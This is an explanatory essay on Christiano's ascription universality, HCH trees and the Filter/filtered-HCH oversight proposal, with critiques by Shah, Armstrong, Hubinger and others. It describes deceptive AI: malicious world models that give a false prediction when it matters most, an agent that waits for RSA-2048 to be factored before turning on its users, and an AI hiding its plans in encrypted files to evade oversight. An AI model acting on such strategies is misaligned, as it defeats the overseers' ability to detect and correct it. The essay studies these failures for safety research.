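Some of the world models may be malicious. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who want to know what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. A sensor will eventually pass the result to an inductor, a program that predicts the next items in a sequence, so people can ask the inductor to predict the result now instead of waiting. The inductor uses the universal prior, which treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight.

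One of these programs may simulate a world with intelligent inhabitants who have worked out that somebody will act on the inductor's predictions. They could predict the sensor accurately until they gained influence, then give a false prediction when it matters most. A planner that relied on this hypothesis would choose actions that served the inhabitants' goals. Nobody could detect the plan from the hypothesis's record, which would be excellent until the false prediction.

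Christiano sees two ways a universal tree could neutralize such hypotheses. The first is for people to ask the tree to examine each hypothesis and throw out the malicious ones. A malicious hypothesis knows its own goals, so a tree that dominates it also knows them and can report them.

The other way is to ask the tree for a better prior, that is, better probabilities for the hypotheses before any observations. The simulated inhabitants need a prior to predict what our sensor will show. If the tree is universal, its prior should be better than theirs, so the tree as a whole should predict better than they do, and they should lose influence. Suppose that at each step the tree's combined hypotheses give a probability of 0.9 to what happens and the inhabitants give it 0.8. Each observation then multiplies the malicious hypothesis's weight relative to the tree's by 0.8/0.9, so after 100 observations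 that relative weight has shrunk by a factor of about 130,000.

This works only if the tree predicts strictly better than the inhabitants. If the inhabitants predict equally well, their hypothesis keeps its initial share of the weight no matter how many observations come in. Dominance allows such ties, since a tree can dominate a reasoner that knows just as much. In a tie, the tree would have to give malicious hypotheses little weight from the start, which again requires recognising them.

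Even an honest world model may be hard to use. If the model is a detailed physics simulation made of particles and forces, a utility function that values human happiness has to identify the humans in it and determine whether they are happy. Universality is at least necessary for this, because any fact the model "knows" may matter to the evaluation. Shah says it might also be sufficient, if we can say that a physics simulation knows whether the people in it are happy. But this depends on details of what "know" means that nobody has worked out, and on what kind of universality is possible in practice.

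### How hostile reasoning could arise inside the tree

All these applications rely on the tree's answers, but a very large tree may contain hostile reasoning even if every person in it means well. Shah considers a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people, who can pass advice along with their questions and answers. Some advice spreads further, for example because it includes a persuasive reason to pass it on. People also reword the advice they receive, and the versions that spread best become the most common. This is natural selection among ideas, and in a tree this large it should be much stronger than the selection that produced humans.

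Evolution produced creatures with goals without anyone intending it. Selection among ideas might similarly produce patterns of reasoning that pursue goals of their own, and some of them might mislead the people in the tree or whoever reads its final answer. The most durable ideas would probably be ones that people repair as they pass them on. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashed people into copying it might stop working after one copying mistake, but a person who receives a slightly garbled version of an attractive doctrine will often restore the missing part from common sense.

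Restricting people to inputs they can handle, as Christiano suggests, may not protect the tree as a whole. *Towards formalizing universality* warns that a team may behave badly on exotic inputs even if each member is sheltered from inputs that are exotic to them. Shah wanted a more concrete example of how this could happen. One possibility is that the people in the tree carry out the steps of a program without knowing that it plans how to deceive them. Each person might see only two numbers to add, neither of which would look suspicious.

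### Filter and filtered-HCH

Christiano proposes that the tree look for such reasoning in its own work. He defines two procedures, Filter and filtered-HCH, which call each other. Filtered-HCH takes a question and returns an answer, just as HCH does, but with a check before the answer comes out:

1. A person receives the question and works out an answer. Any sub-questions go to filtered-HCH.
2. The tree keeps a transcript of the questions, sub-questions and answers, and filtered-HCH passes it to Filter.
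3. If Filter accepts the transcript, filtered-HCH returns the answer. Otherwise it returns the symbol ⊥, which means that there is no answer it can trust.

Filter takes a transcript and decides whether it is problematic:

1. It asks filtered-HCH for the best argument that the transcript is problematic.
2. It asks filtered-HCH whether, in light of this argument, people should treat the transcript as problematic.
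3. It does the whole check three times and goes with the majority.

Suppose Hugh asks which of two transit systems is safer. Several levels down, a copy recommends a signalling program and tells everyone who reads the recommendation to repeat it. Forty other copies do so. Hugh sees only a short summary in favour of the system that uses this program. Filter gets the best argument against the transcript, which is that forty people repeated the same recommendation and none of them tested the program. It then checks whether this makes the transcript problematic, and the answer is yes. If at least one more of the three checks gives the same result, the tree returns ⊥ instead of passing the recommendation on.

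In ordinary HCH, a person who asks a sub-question trusts the answer and builds on it, but a checker who reads the same answer in the transcript treats it as untrusted and examines it.

Universality gives the checkers a chance to catch a hostile computation inside the tree that plans to corrupt it. Without universality, they might look at every line of the transcript and still miss the plan. A computation with such a plan in some sense knows why the plan could work. A filtered-HCH that dominates every computation a smaller HCH could contain knows this too, and can report it as the best argument against the transcript.

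Since Filter and filtered-HCH call each other, a check may itself need checking. As in HCH, budgets have to prevent an endless chain of checks, and the initial budget has to cover both the work and the more demanding checks. Christiano's definition also leaves the people in the tree to decide what "problematic" means. If they interpret it too narrowly, hostile reasoning may get through, and if they interpret it too broadly, the tree may return ⊥ for many harmless questions.

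### How much a vote of three checks could help

Shah gives a rough estimate of how reliable this check could be. Suppose an HCH computation with a budget of n becomes malicious with probability ε, and a check needs a budget of kn. The check then involves about k times as many consultations, so the probability that it becomes malicious is about kε. With ε = 0.0001 and k = 10, that probability is about 0.001.

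A single check would therefore be less reliable than the computation it examines. But a malicious transcript gets past a vote of three only if at least two of the checks fail. Writing p for the probability that one check fails, the probability that at least two fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

This is three in a million, about 33 times smaller than the original one in ten thousand. Shah leaves out the factor of 3 and gives k²ε², which comes to one in a million. In both versions the benefit depends on the overhead. With the factor of 3 included, the vote at k = 58 would fail about as often as one unchecked computation, with a probability of about 0.0001.

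Three in a million is the probability that a malicious transcript gets through once it exists. If the original computation and its checks also fail independently, the probability that a malicious transcript both arises and gets through is 0.0001 × 0.000003, or three in ten billion.

The vote works well because each check gives a yes-or-no answer. If three honest people each planned a transit system, their plans would probably all differ, so nobody could pick out a dishonest plan by seeing which two matched. Shah considers filtered-HCH a significant improvement on an earlier proposal by Christiano for making a tree more reliable, because a majority vote works much better for the question "is there a problem?" than for open-ended questions.

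All of this assumes that failures are independent. The probability ε has to be the same for every input, whatever happened in earlier consultations, and one check's failure must not make another's more likely. The estimate also assumes that a check catches every malicious transcript unless the check itself becomes malicious. This last assumption relies on universality.

But the three checks all read the same transcript. Suppose one in a hundred malicious transcripts contains a passage that corrupts anyone who examines it. All three checks then fail on those transcripts, so at least 1% of malicious transcripts get through, more than 3,000 times the estimate. More checks wouldn't help, because they would read the same passage.

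The same difficulty arises with questions. A failure rate of one in ten thousand could mean that every question has a small chance of going wrong, or that one question in ten thousand always goes wrong. In the second case, asking again gives the same bad result, and anyone who knows the question can cause a failure whenever they like. The optimizer in max-HCH might also find such questions, even if they are extremely rare.

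Christiano considers this harder case too. As Shah understands the proposal, any malicious computation has to run on top of people who mean well, so only a small part of the tree's work can be malicious. A small instance of filtered-HCH may be able to detect that part while being too small to run the malicious computation itself. Shah says he particularly doesn't understand this argument, and doesn't understand the post as a whole well enough to give an opinion on it. His estimate therefore covers what voting could achieve against random failures, but not how well filtered-HCH would resist deliberate attacks.

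### An agent that waits for RSA-2048

Christiano accepts that universality has a limit. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes that are extremely difficult to find. Suppose an agent has learned to behave well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, and then to turn against its users. It would behave perfectly throughout training, because nobody would show it the factors, and might do so for years afterwards.

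This agent breaks the assumption that an agent always chooses the action with the higher reward. The overseer would give the betrayal a very low reward, but the betrayal happens after training, when no overseer is watching. Universality doesn't solve the problem, because it only means that the overseer knows what the agent knows now. If the agent spent its training planning the betrayal, a universal overseer would know of the plan. But the agent may instead contain a rule that has never been triggered, and then we can't really say that it knows it will betray anyone.

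Christiano proposes adversarial training as a remedy. Another system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the agent behave unacceptably, and further training teaches the agent to behave well on them. In this case the adversary would need to factor RSA-2048 to produce the input. It could multiply two other large primes and present the product as RSA-2048, but the agent could compare the two numbers and detect the difference.

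Christiano would therefore let the adversary use pseudo-inputs, which describe a situation without producing it, such as "the agent sees that RSA-2048 has been factored". The adversary also needs interpretability techniques, because it is unlikely to find the right situation if it can't see how the agent works. Some pseudo-inputs are unfair. No agent could behave acceptably in "the world in which the agent kills all humans", since the description already includes the unacceptable behaviour. The rules have to let the adversary find a bad pseudo-input whenever there is one, while still making it possible for a good agent to pass every test.

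Shah had been sceptical of an earlier version of this plan but became significantly more optimistic after reading the new one. He had thought that verification, which uses mathematical methods to check how a system behaves, was meant to prove that an agent is beneficial. He now saw that its role is to supply tools such as pseudo-inputs, which make the adversary's job easier. He also realised that interpretability techniques are meant to help the overseer and the adversary, who, unlike humans, can become more capable along with the agent.

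He still thinks a guarantee would be hard to get, because adversarial training would have to remove every vulnerability. It might be enough to find the situations in which the agent deliberately works against its users, and he hopes these are easier to recognise than mistakes in general. Experiments could provide evidence about this. But even if the method succeeded in every trial, an agent might contain a rule, like the one about RSA-2048, that only a future event would trigger.

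## Whether beliefs can be ascribed to any computation

To pass the test, a tree has to dominate every reasonable set of beliefs that anyone could ascribe to a computation, so the result depends on which ascriptions count as reasonable. Christiano has no precise answer, and in *Towards formalizing universality* he calls this the biggest source of informality in his definition. The test could miss some of an AI system's knowledge if the definition allows too few ascriptions, and no tree could pass if it allows too many.

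Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a more basic objection in the comments. He had shown that inferring preferences from outputs is impossible in general, and he said inferring beliefs from outputs seems to have the same problem. Unless an agent is perfectly rational, someone has to put in assumptions about its irrationality by hand. Armstrong said this amounts to "prescribing beliefs", because our interpretation then determines what the agent believes. He thought Christiano's two exceptions, the liar and the Spanish speaker, were cases of a much more general problem.

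### Armstrong's result about preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI system that watches a person and tries to work out what she wants. They assume that it already knows her policy π, which gives the action she takes in every possible situation. They describe her with a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. The system has to find a p and an R that together produce her behaviour:

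p(R) = π

Suppose a woman orders tea every morning in a café that also serves coffee. She may like tea and choose well, prefer coffee and reliably choose the wrong drink, or not care and order tea out of habit. Watching her for longer can't show which explanation is right, because all three predict every order she will ever place. Any reward function fits her behaviour, since it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs her policy π.

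Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of p and R. They find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner always outputs π.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
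- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these adds only a few lines to a description of π. A sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to include the size of every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and their arguments are mostly qualitative.

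Even if we found the sensible explanation, an opposite explanation of about the same length would fit the same behaviour. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p treats its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A woman who loves tea and chooses well behaves exactly like one who hates tea and chooses badly, and we can't tell which she is by preferring the simpler explanation. An assistant that guessed wrong could do great harm. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

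Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people cannot have learned these from observation alone. They also call the explanations they are looking for "reasonable", meaning compatible with human judgements about rationality. They add that anyone who could formalize this notion would probably have solved the whole problem.

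### Why a wrong ascription may do no harm

Beliefs have the same ambiguity. Suppose a program advises the farmer to drill a well that costs 3, where water would be worth 10. If the program is trying to make money for her, it must give water a probability above 0.3, since 10 times that probability has to be more than 3. If it is trying to lose her money, it must give water a probability below 0.3. If it recommends drilling everywhere, we can't infer anything about its beliefs from its advice.

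Christiano doesn't need to choose between these ways of ascribing beliefs, because the tree has to compete with all of them. Inferring beliefs from a program's apparent goal resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes a more general stance that also includes agents that pursue their preferences badly. More than one stance may fit the same program.

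The dominance formula also makes a wrong ascription less harmful than a wrong guess about preferences. It uses the program's beliefs 𝔼² only inside Φ, the information the observer receives, and doesn't require them to be accurate. Suppose a strange ascription procedure reverses the beliefs of the program that has only the electrical survey, so that it "believes" in water with probability 0.2 when the survey is positive and 0.8 when it is negative. A farmer who knows about the reversal hears 0.2 and concludes that the survey was positive, so her own estimate rises to 0.8, just as it did before. The tree with both surveys still dominates the program, and the tree with only the seismic survey still doesn't.

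An assistant has to act on one reward function, so confusing R with −R could be disastrous. But a tree has to take account of the information in the program's beliefs, and reversing a table of beliefs in a known way preserves that information. Armstrong's result shows that beliefs are not unique, which Christiano accepts, but it doesn't by itself make the definition incoherent.

The objection is more serious for uses of universality that depend on a program's goals. Christiano proposes, for example, asking a universal tree which world models are malicious, on the grounds that a malicious model knows its own goals. But if the model's behaviour fits two opposite goals equally well, it is unclear which one it "knows". It would be safer to ask what the model will do, such as whether it will give a false prediction when a lot depends on it. That question has an answer whichever goal we ascribe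 to the model.

### Three very simple programs

An adding machine is a good test of Christiano's reply that arbitrary fixed beliefs are easy to dominate. Suppose one procedure ascribes to the machine the belief that there are infinitely many twin primes, and another the belief that there are only finitely many. One of these beliefs is true, but the observer knows that adding machines have nothing to do with twin primes, so neither ascription changes her mind or gives her a reason to stop trusting the tree.

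If the machine adds 100,000 and 13,327, we can ascribe to it the belief that the total is 113,327. The tree must know this too, and it easily can. A procedure might also test the total for factors and ascribe to the machine the belief that 113,327 is prime. The tree could still know this by running the same test. But suppose the machine displayed RSA-2048 and the procedure found its two prime factors and ascribed them to the machine as a "belief". The observer would trust this belief completely, and the tree would fail unless it could find the factors too, even though the machine had only done addition.

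A program that always says "yes" shows the same difference. It says yes when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, which is correct, but also when asked whether the theorem is false. Taken at face value, its answers give a probability of 1 to both a statement and its opposite. An observer who knows how the program works learns nothing from its answers, so the tree has nothing to match. But if a procedure counts a "yes" as a belief only when it is correct, the program appears to know every truth that anyone can put as a question, although all this knowledge comes from the selection of which answers to count.

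The most difficult of these programs, raised by a commenter, is a theorem prover that searches at random. It generates random strings of symbols, runs each one through a proof checker and prints any that pass. If the only short proof of some theorem is 40 bits long, a random 40-bit string has one chance in about 1.1 trillion of being that proof, so the program will need about a trillion attempts. The program has no insight into mathematics, but once it prints the proof, the observer has an excellent reason to believe the theorem, and the tree has to know it too. In the idealized version, a perfect search finds the proof for the tree, and in the practical version, the tree can read what the program printed.

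Christiano considers a similar case, an automated mathematician that searches for proofs that pass a checker. He would trust its results mainly because he understands why the checker works, and only partly because of its record. So a belief can deserve trust even if the program found it by luck, as long as the program checked it. But before the random prover finds the proof, it has done nothing to make a belief in the theorem accurate. A procedure that credited the prover with every theorem that follows from its axioms would have to finish the search itself.

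### How much work an ascription may do

These examples support Christiano's rule that an ascription must not do the hard work, but they don't show how to measure that work. Limiting the length of the procedure is not enough, because a few lines of code can search through all proofs, given enough time. Limiting its running time would exclude that search, but it might also exclude ascriptions that matter.

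Christiano describes a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room with two people in it, Alice and Bob. The positions of the atoms may determine whether Alice is angry, but nothing in the program's memory is labelled "Alice". Reading her mood from the atoms requires knowing a great deal about people. Christiano says that what counts as reasonable is fuzzy here, and he simply assumes that some reasonable procedure ascribes beliefs about Alice and Bob to the program. The tree would then need a bridging hypothesis, a guess about which atoms stand for which facts.

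We can test whether a program contributed to a procedure's answers by replacing the program with a broken one. If a procedure proves theorems and attributes them to a calculator, it still proves the same theorems when the calculator is broken. But if we scramble the atoms in the simulation, the procedure gets Alice's mood wrong, so the simulation must have contributed something.

But both the computation and the procedure that ascribes beliefs to it can contribute to those beliefs. Suppose an AI system stores its plans in an encrypted file and has deleted the key. Changing the file would change the plans that a codebreaker recovers, so the file passes the test. Yet breaking the code might take more computation than the AI system ever used. If we say the file contains beliefs about the plans, the tree has to break the code, but if we say it doesn't, an AI system can hide knowledge from the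 universality test by encrypting it. An observer with unlimited time to think could decode the file herself and wouldn't need any ascription, but how much decoding the procedure does matters a great deal to a real observer.

One could repair this by treating the procedure as part of the computation. C would then include both the AI system and the codebreaker, and the tree would get a larger budget because C is more complex. Christiano does something similar when he makes C a whole search instead of the computation the search finds. The repair replaces the vague word "reasonable" with a number, the largest amount of decoding that the tree must match. Someone still has to choose this number, and a system that needs slightly more decoding would fall outside the test.

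### A table that someone else filled in

Hubinger's lookup table raises another form of the problem of who did the work. His post, *Nuances with ascription universality*, draws partly on points the researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski made at a workshop. Procedures that use only behaviour can't distinguish a system from a list of its outputs. If the list contains the moves of a strong chess program, and we assume the list is "trying" to win, we will ascribe the same beliefs about chess to it as to the program. Only a procedure that examines the inner workings will find reasoning in the program and none in the list.

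Christiano nonetheless considers the list easy to dominate, because dominance depends on how we describe a computation. If the observer hears only that the list pairs chess positions with moves, she has no reason to trust the moves beyond what she can judge for herself. For all she knows, someone chose them at random. She would trust them much more if she learned that a strong program had chosen them. But that is information about how the list was made, so the computation to dominate is now the program that made it.

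For a neural network, the corresponding process is its training. Hubinger thinks a definition can include training fairly easily by also counting the beliefs of any system that helped create the one we are examining. He is more worried about whether anyone could give such a guarantee in practice.

Including the training process also makes the test more demanding, because training a network usually takes far more computation than getting one answer from it, so a tree that has to dominate the process needs a much larger budget. Engineers also wrote the training code, and other AI systems may have helped them or produced some of the data, so we have to decide how far back to go. We can do this by asking which earlier stages could have introduced knowledge or plans that worry us. These could include an AI system that wrote part of the training data, but probably not the company that made the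 cooling fans.

### Honest systems and well-informed systems

Hubinger's version of the definition concerns whether one system's stated beliefs are as informative as any others we could ascribe to it, while Christiano's compares two systems, A and C. If we let C be A itself and ask whether A's statements dominate its own hidden beliefs, we get something very like Hubinger's version.

Still, a system can pass either version and fail the other. The table shows how four systems do on both, with the electrical-survey program as C. It covers only questions about the site, meaning the water and the two survey results.

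| System | States everything it knows (Hubinger) | Dominates the electrical-survey program (Christiano) |
|---|---|---|
| Streetlight that turns on at dusk | yes | no |
| Honest tree with only the seismic survey | yes | no |
| Honest tree with both surveys | yes | yes |
| Tree with both surveys that answers as if it had only the electrical one | no | yes |

The last tree in the table conceals the seismic result, but its statements are as good as the electrical program's, so it dominates that program. If an AI system concealed a plan in the same way, Christiano's version would detect the concealment only if we also treated that system as C and compared its hidden beliefs with what its overseer knew.

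Hubinger's version also differs from Christiano's in its use of the word "information". Suppose a system always states the opposite of what it believes, and we know it does. We can reverse its statements, so they contain all its information, and the system passes Hubinger's version as worded. But it fails Christiano's formula, which requires the observer to take A's numbers at face value.

The person who proposed the streetlight in *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* later suggested that the definitions could be reconciled if Hubinger's version describes C, the computation that an overseer has to dominate. If C's output makes everything it knows explicit, an overseer who understands that output and can rely on it should be able to match C. On this reading the streetlight is no longer a counterexample, because it is very easy to oversee, even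 though it would be a hopeless overseer.

This suggests that developers can make oversight work either by building an overseer that discovers what an AI system knows or by training the system to state what it knows. If the training succeeds, the overseer's task becomes much easier. But checking that it succeeded requires comparing the system's statements with what it might be concealing, which raises the problem of reasonable ascription again.

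Christiano expected the right definition to eventually serve both for informed oversight and for securing HCH against hostile reasoning inside it. He did not define Irving's "belief closure", but the name suggests a set of stated beliefs that already includes anything one could learn by interpreting the system differently.

### A definition without the word "belief"

*Universality and the "Filter"* (2021), written under Hubinger's mentorship, tries to avoid the difficulty by removing the word "belief". Its author counted 60 uses of the word in Christiano's post and objects that they refer to several different things, none of which is quite what people mean when they talk about human beliefs.

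The replacement is "action-shaping intelligible information". The author treats a computation as something that receives the state of the world as input and takes actions, such as printing a sentence or wiping a computer's memory. The information consists of facts that we can put into sentences, such as "the sky is blue", and that help determine the computation's actions. If a program prints an umbrella advertisement because it is raining, then "it is raining" is part of its action-shaping information.

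The new definition has an advantage over Christiano's treatment of the adding machine. He allows the machine to have beliefs about what pleases God and then argues that they are harmless. Under the new definition, the machine has no such information, because nothing about God affects its sums. The new terms also separate what a computation does from the facts that led it to do so, which makes it easier to see what an ascription means.

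But the definition needs a rule for deciding which facts shape which actions. The author says that without a causal constraint, the list could include a lot of arbitrary information, and that such a constraint requires a theory of causation and some causal assumptions, which the post doesn't provide. These assumptions would serve much the same purpose as Christiano's word "reasonable" and Armstrong's normative assumptions. The author also expects that a computation's actions will usually fit more than one list, so the ambiguity remains.

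The new definition may also miss knowledge that matters for safety. An AI system might know about a weakness in its overseer's computer but have no use for it yet, so the knowledge would not have affected any of its actions so far. We would have to ask what the system would do in other situations, and the relevant one might be a situation that nobody has thought of.

Mathematical facts are a further difficulty for causal theories. We can use a causal theory to work out what the advertising program would have done in dry weather, since we can imagine a dry day. But to decide whether the primality of 113,327 shaped a program's output, we would have to work out what the program would have done if that number had been composite. Christiano was unsure anyone could make this same impossible supposition precise.

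## Whose trust the definition measures, and whether such trust is coherent

Two people could agree on which ascriptions are reasonable and still disagree about whether a tree is universal, because dominance depends on what an observer trusts. Her trust has to be unusually complete, holding even when the tree contradicts her and covering questions about the tree itself.

### Accepting the tree's answer over one's own

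Shah shows how demanding this is by using the tree's own answer as the information Φ. Suppose the observer learns that the tree's number for X is about y. Then

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X] ≈ y] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | 𝔼¹[X] ≈ y] ≈ y

The equality is the dominance formula. The last step holds because anyone who knows that the tree's number is about y expects it to be about y. So the observer must expect X to be about y, whatever she thought before. This conclusion applies even if the observer is far more complex than the computations the tree has to dominate. Shah describes this as discarding our own position and adopting the tree's.

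Suppose the farmer remembers that an old well near the spot ran dry, so before any survey she gives water a probability of only 0.1. Both surveys are positive, and the tree, which has no information about the well, answers 0.94. Two positive results are 16 times as likely over water as over dry ground, so her odds rise from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64, and she should not accept the tree's answer. The tree therefore doesn't dominate the electrical-survey program for her, although it did for a farmer with no memory of the well. A tree that included this information would answer 0.64 and pass.

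The formula therefore describes a case where the observer's evidence adds nothing because the tree has already used it. It isn't a rule for ignoring evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" account of when people should rely on AI systems, partly because it keeps them thinking about the question instead of letting their expertise decline. A farmer who weighs all her evidence gets 0.64 in the example. If a tree dominates for her, weighing all her evidence gives her the tree's number.

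It follows that the tree must know every fact the observer knows. Suppose she is certain of some fact, and let Y be 1 if the fact is true and 0 otherwise. The left side of the formula is then 1 whatever else she learns, so her best guess at the tree's number for Y must also be 1. That best guess is an average over the numbers the tree might give, and none of them can be above 1, so she must be sure that the tree gives exactly 1.

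Her trust has one limit, because Φ can contain only information about the tree and the program. If a neighbour who has drilled nearby tells the farmer what he thinks, she may change her mind without violating the formula.

### Secrets that the tree cannot know

A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* asked what happens if X is a random number that the observer has just thought up. No tree could know it, so no tree could satisfy the formula. The commenter suggested a weaker condition:

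𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

This means that once the observer has heard the tree's number for X, nothing else about the two reasoners changes her estimate. The secret number is no longer a problem, because she already knows it. She can also disagree with the tree.

Christiano agreed that relaxing the requirement would be nice but gave a counterexample. Let Y be a bit (a 0 or a 1) that the observer knows and the tree doesn't. Let Z[0] and Z[1] be two hard-to-estimate quantities that the tree and the program both know and the observer doesn't. Let X = Z[Y].

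Suppose the farmer has secretly decided to drill in her west field rather than her east field. In each field the water is either 10 or 30 metres down, with equal probability, and the two depths are independent. X is the depth of the water where she will drill. If the depths differ, the tree answers 20, because it has no information about which field she chose. From this the farmer learns only that the depths differ, so her estimate is also 20. She then learns that the program's number for the west field is 30, and her estimate changes to 30. The weaker condition fails, even though the tree knows everything the program knows.

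The farmer could solve this by asking about the west field instead of "the field where I will drill". More generally, she could tell the tree any fact that bears on her question, but only if she can put it into words and remembers to mention it.

Christiano accepts that different observers will reach different verdicts. He says a debate that he judges may be universal for him, but a debate judged by Alice can't be universal for him unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. Similarly, Google's engineers might conclude that an AI system serves its users reasonably well, while a user with other beliefs disagrees. The engineers could build the system to defer to the user's beliefs, but someone would still have to judge, using their own beliefs, whether it does so. Christiano thinks this is normal for any product. He also hopes a better definition will remove the observer, probably by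 saying what makes a belief justified. But philosophers have worked on that problem for a long time without making the kind of progress he needs, and he sees no immediate way to attack it.

### Judging the tree from a less informed position

It is harder for a tree to match the observer's knowledge when the people in it work under restrictions. Christiano wants to limit what they read so that nothing can corrupt them, but some knowledge and skills are available only to people who can read a lot at once. An editor may recognise a plagiarised novel after three chapters but not from single sentences. A tree of editors who see only single sentences lacks something that an unrestricted editor knows, so it can't be universal for her.

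Christiano proposes evaluating such a tree from the position of a similarly restricted observer. He admits that this risks begging the question, since someone has to decide whether the restricted position is good enough. A reader objected in the comments that the sensible default is not to trust a position less informed than one's own.

Christiano answered with an example. Suppose he convinced you that if you didn't know much chemistry, you would expect a certain AI system to produce good outcomes. He says you should be pretty happy with that and overall still not expect a safety problem, even though the system might cause a chemical disaster that would be obvious to you given the chemistry you actually know.

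The example is less persuasive for disasters that the AI system causes deliberately. If the system knows enough chemistry to cause one, a tree that really is better informed than the system knows that chemistry too. The remaining danger is mainly an accident that the system and the tree both overlook and that a chemist could notice by reading the plan. But a chemist might also see that the tree's answers about chemicals are poor, in which case the ignorant observer was wrong to trust the tree.

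Christiano sees the exchange as a sign that the definition is deficient, because nobody should need to prove a statement about what they would expect if they knew less. He still thinks that any proof that an AI system is safe would probably be written from a restricted point of view, since nobody could put everything they know into a proof. He expects the definition to change before this matters in practice.

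### Whether trust is enough for safety

Christiano argues that this kind of trust is good enough because it removes our reason to expect trouble. This bothered Shimi when he first read it, because it seemed to imply that we needn't care about a risk we can't see, even if we could see it by being smarter or more thorough. He strongly disagreed with that.

Hubinger answered that the definition also covers what people would think after learning any finite amount of information about the beliefs of the tree and the computation. As Shimi puts it, no such research would convince us of the risk. Shimi then no longer thought Christiano's argument was trivially wrong, though he still wasn't sure that trust was enough.

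Hubinger's answer is right about how strong the condition is, but the formula doesn't quite guarantee that research will find nothing alarming. The farmer's estimate changes a great deal as she learns about the two reasoners, and the formula only requires her best guess at the tree's answer to change with it. If she found a dangerous plan among the program's beliefs, she would expect the tree to warn her about it. The formula only rules out her finding evidence about the two reasoners that worries her and that she expects the tree to dismiss.

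There are also mistakes that no amount of this research could correct. Suppose the farmer believes that both surveys are right 80% of the time, and the tree uses the same figure, but the instruments are broken and give random results. She will still trust the tree after studying every number in both tables, because the tables contain exactly what she expects. Only half the sites where the tree answers 0.94 have water, but she would have to drill some wells to find that out. So an observer also needs good reasons for her initial beliefs about what makes a reasoner reliable.

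### When the question is about the tree's answer

Christiano warns that his formula becomes particularly tricky when X depends on what the two reasoners do. Suppose a machine pays one dollar minus the tree's estimate, in dollars, of what the machine will pay. If the tree answers 0.3, the machine pays 0.7. The only correct answer is 0.5, the solution of x = 1 − x, and the formula gives the same result. If the observer learned that the tree's answer was above 0.5, she would expect a payment below 0.5, and the two sides of the formula would differ. She must therefore be certain that the tree will answer 0.5.

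A tree can work this out, but no tree can give a right answer about a machine that pays a full dollar if the tree's answer is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The observer can't give any probability to an answer above 0.5, because the machine would then pay nothing, or to one below 0.5, because it would then pay a dollar. She would have to be certain that the answer is exactly 0.5, but the machine pays nothing in that case too, so the formula would require 0 to equal 0.5.

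Christiano's restriction to nice properties doesn't prevent this, because "above 0.5" and "below 0.5" are both nice. X must also be restricted to quantities that change gradually as the numbers in the tables change. The first machine satisfies this restriction and the second doesn't. Under this restriction, a consistent set of answers always exists. This follows from Andrey Tychonoff's extension of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous rule that turns one table of numbers between 0 and 1 into another leaves at least one table unchanged.

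The existence of consistent answers doesn't mean that a tree can find them. Christiano's post doesn't discuss the following problem, but it follows from his formula in a few lines. Let Y be any question, such as whether there is water, and let X be the tree's own number for Y. The formula becomes

𝔼[𝔼¹[Y] | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[𝔼¹[Y]] | Φ]

The left side of the formula is the tree's answer to Y, and the right side is its answer when someone asks what it would answer to Y. Suppose the observer thinks the tree might say 0.94 about water but predict that it would say 0.8. Let Φ be "the answer is above 0.9 and the prediction is below 0.85". Given Φ, the left side is above 0.9 and the right side is below 0.85, so the formula fails. The same argument works for any two numbers that differ. So the tree dominates a program only if the observer is certain that the tree predicts its own answers perfectly.

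For a single question, people in the tree could do this with a simple habit. When someone asks Hugh what he would answer to Y, he works on Y exactly as if they had asked him Y directly. He shouldn't pass Y to a copy, because the copy would have a smaller budget and might give a different answer.

The habit doesn't work for questions about many answers at once. For example, let X be the average of the tree's numbers for a thousand yes-or-no questions, each of which uses its whole budget of ten consultations. X changes gradually with the table, so the tree has to predict it perfectly too. Computing X directly takes ten thousand consultations, but the tree can make only ten. Some lists of questions may allow a shortcut, but almost certainly not all of them do. A tree with a fixed budget therefore probably can't satisfy the formula exactly, however simple the program is, because this argument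 doesn't depend on the program.

A larger budget only makes the list of questions harder, so a better fix is to exclude quantities that depend on the tree's own answers. This loses little in informed oversight, where the overseer mainly has to know what the agent knows. We can't exclude questions about the program's beliefs in the same way, since an overseer may need to ask them.

### Experts who are unsure of their own opinions

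Philosophers have studied a very similar formula. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, under which your current probability for something should be r, given that your future probability for it will be r. In 1988, Haim Gaifman described an expert similarly, as a source whose probability you adopt when you learn it. *Deference Done Right* lists other things that people might treat as experts, including objective chances and highly rational agents.

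*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) groups van Fraassen's and Gaifman's proposals as Reflection principles. In its version, someone who learns all of an expert's probabilities should adopt them all. Christiano's formula implies this principle if the tree has finitely many possible tables, because Φ can pick out one table. His formula then adds information about a second reasoner.

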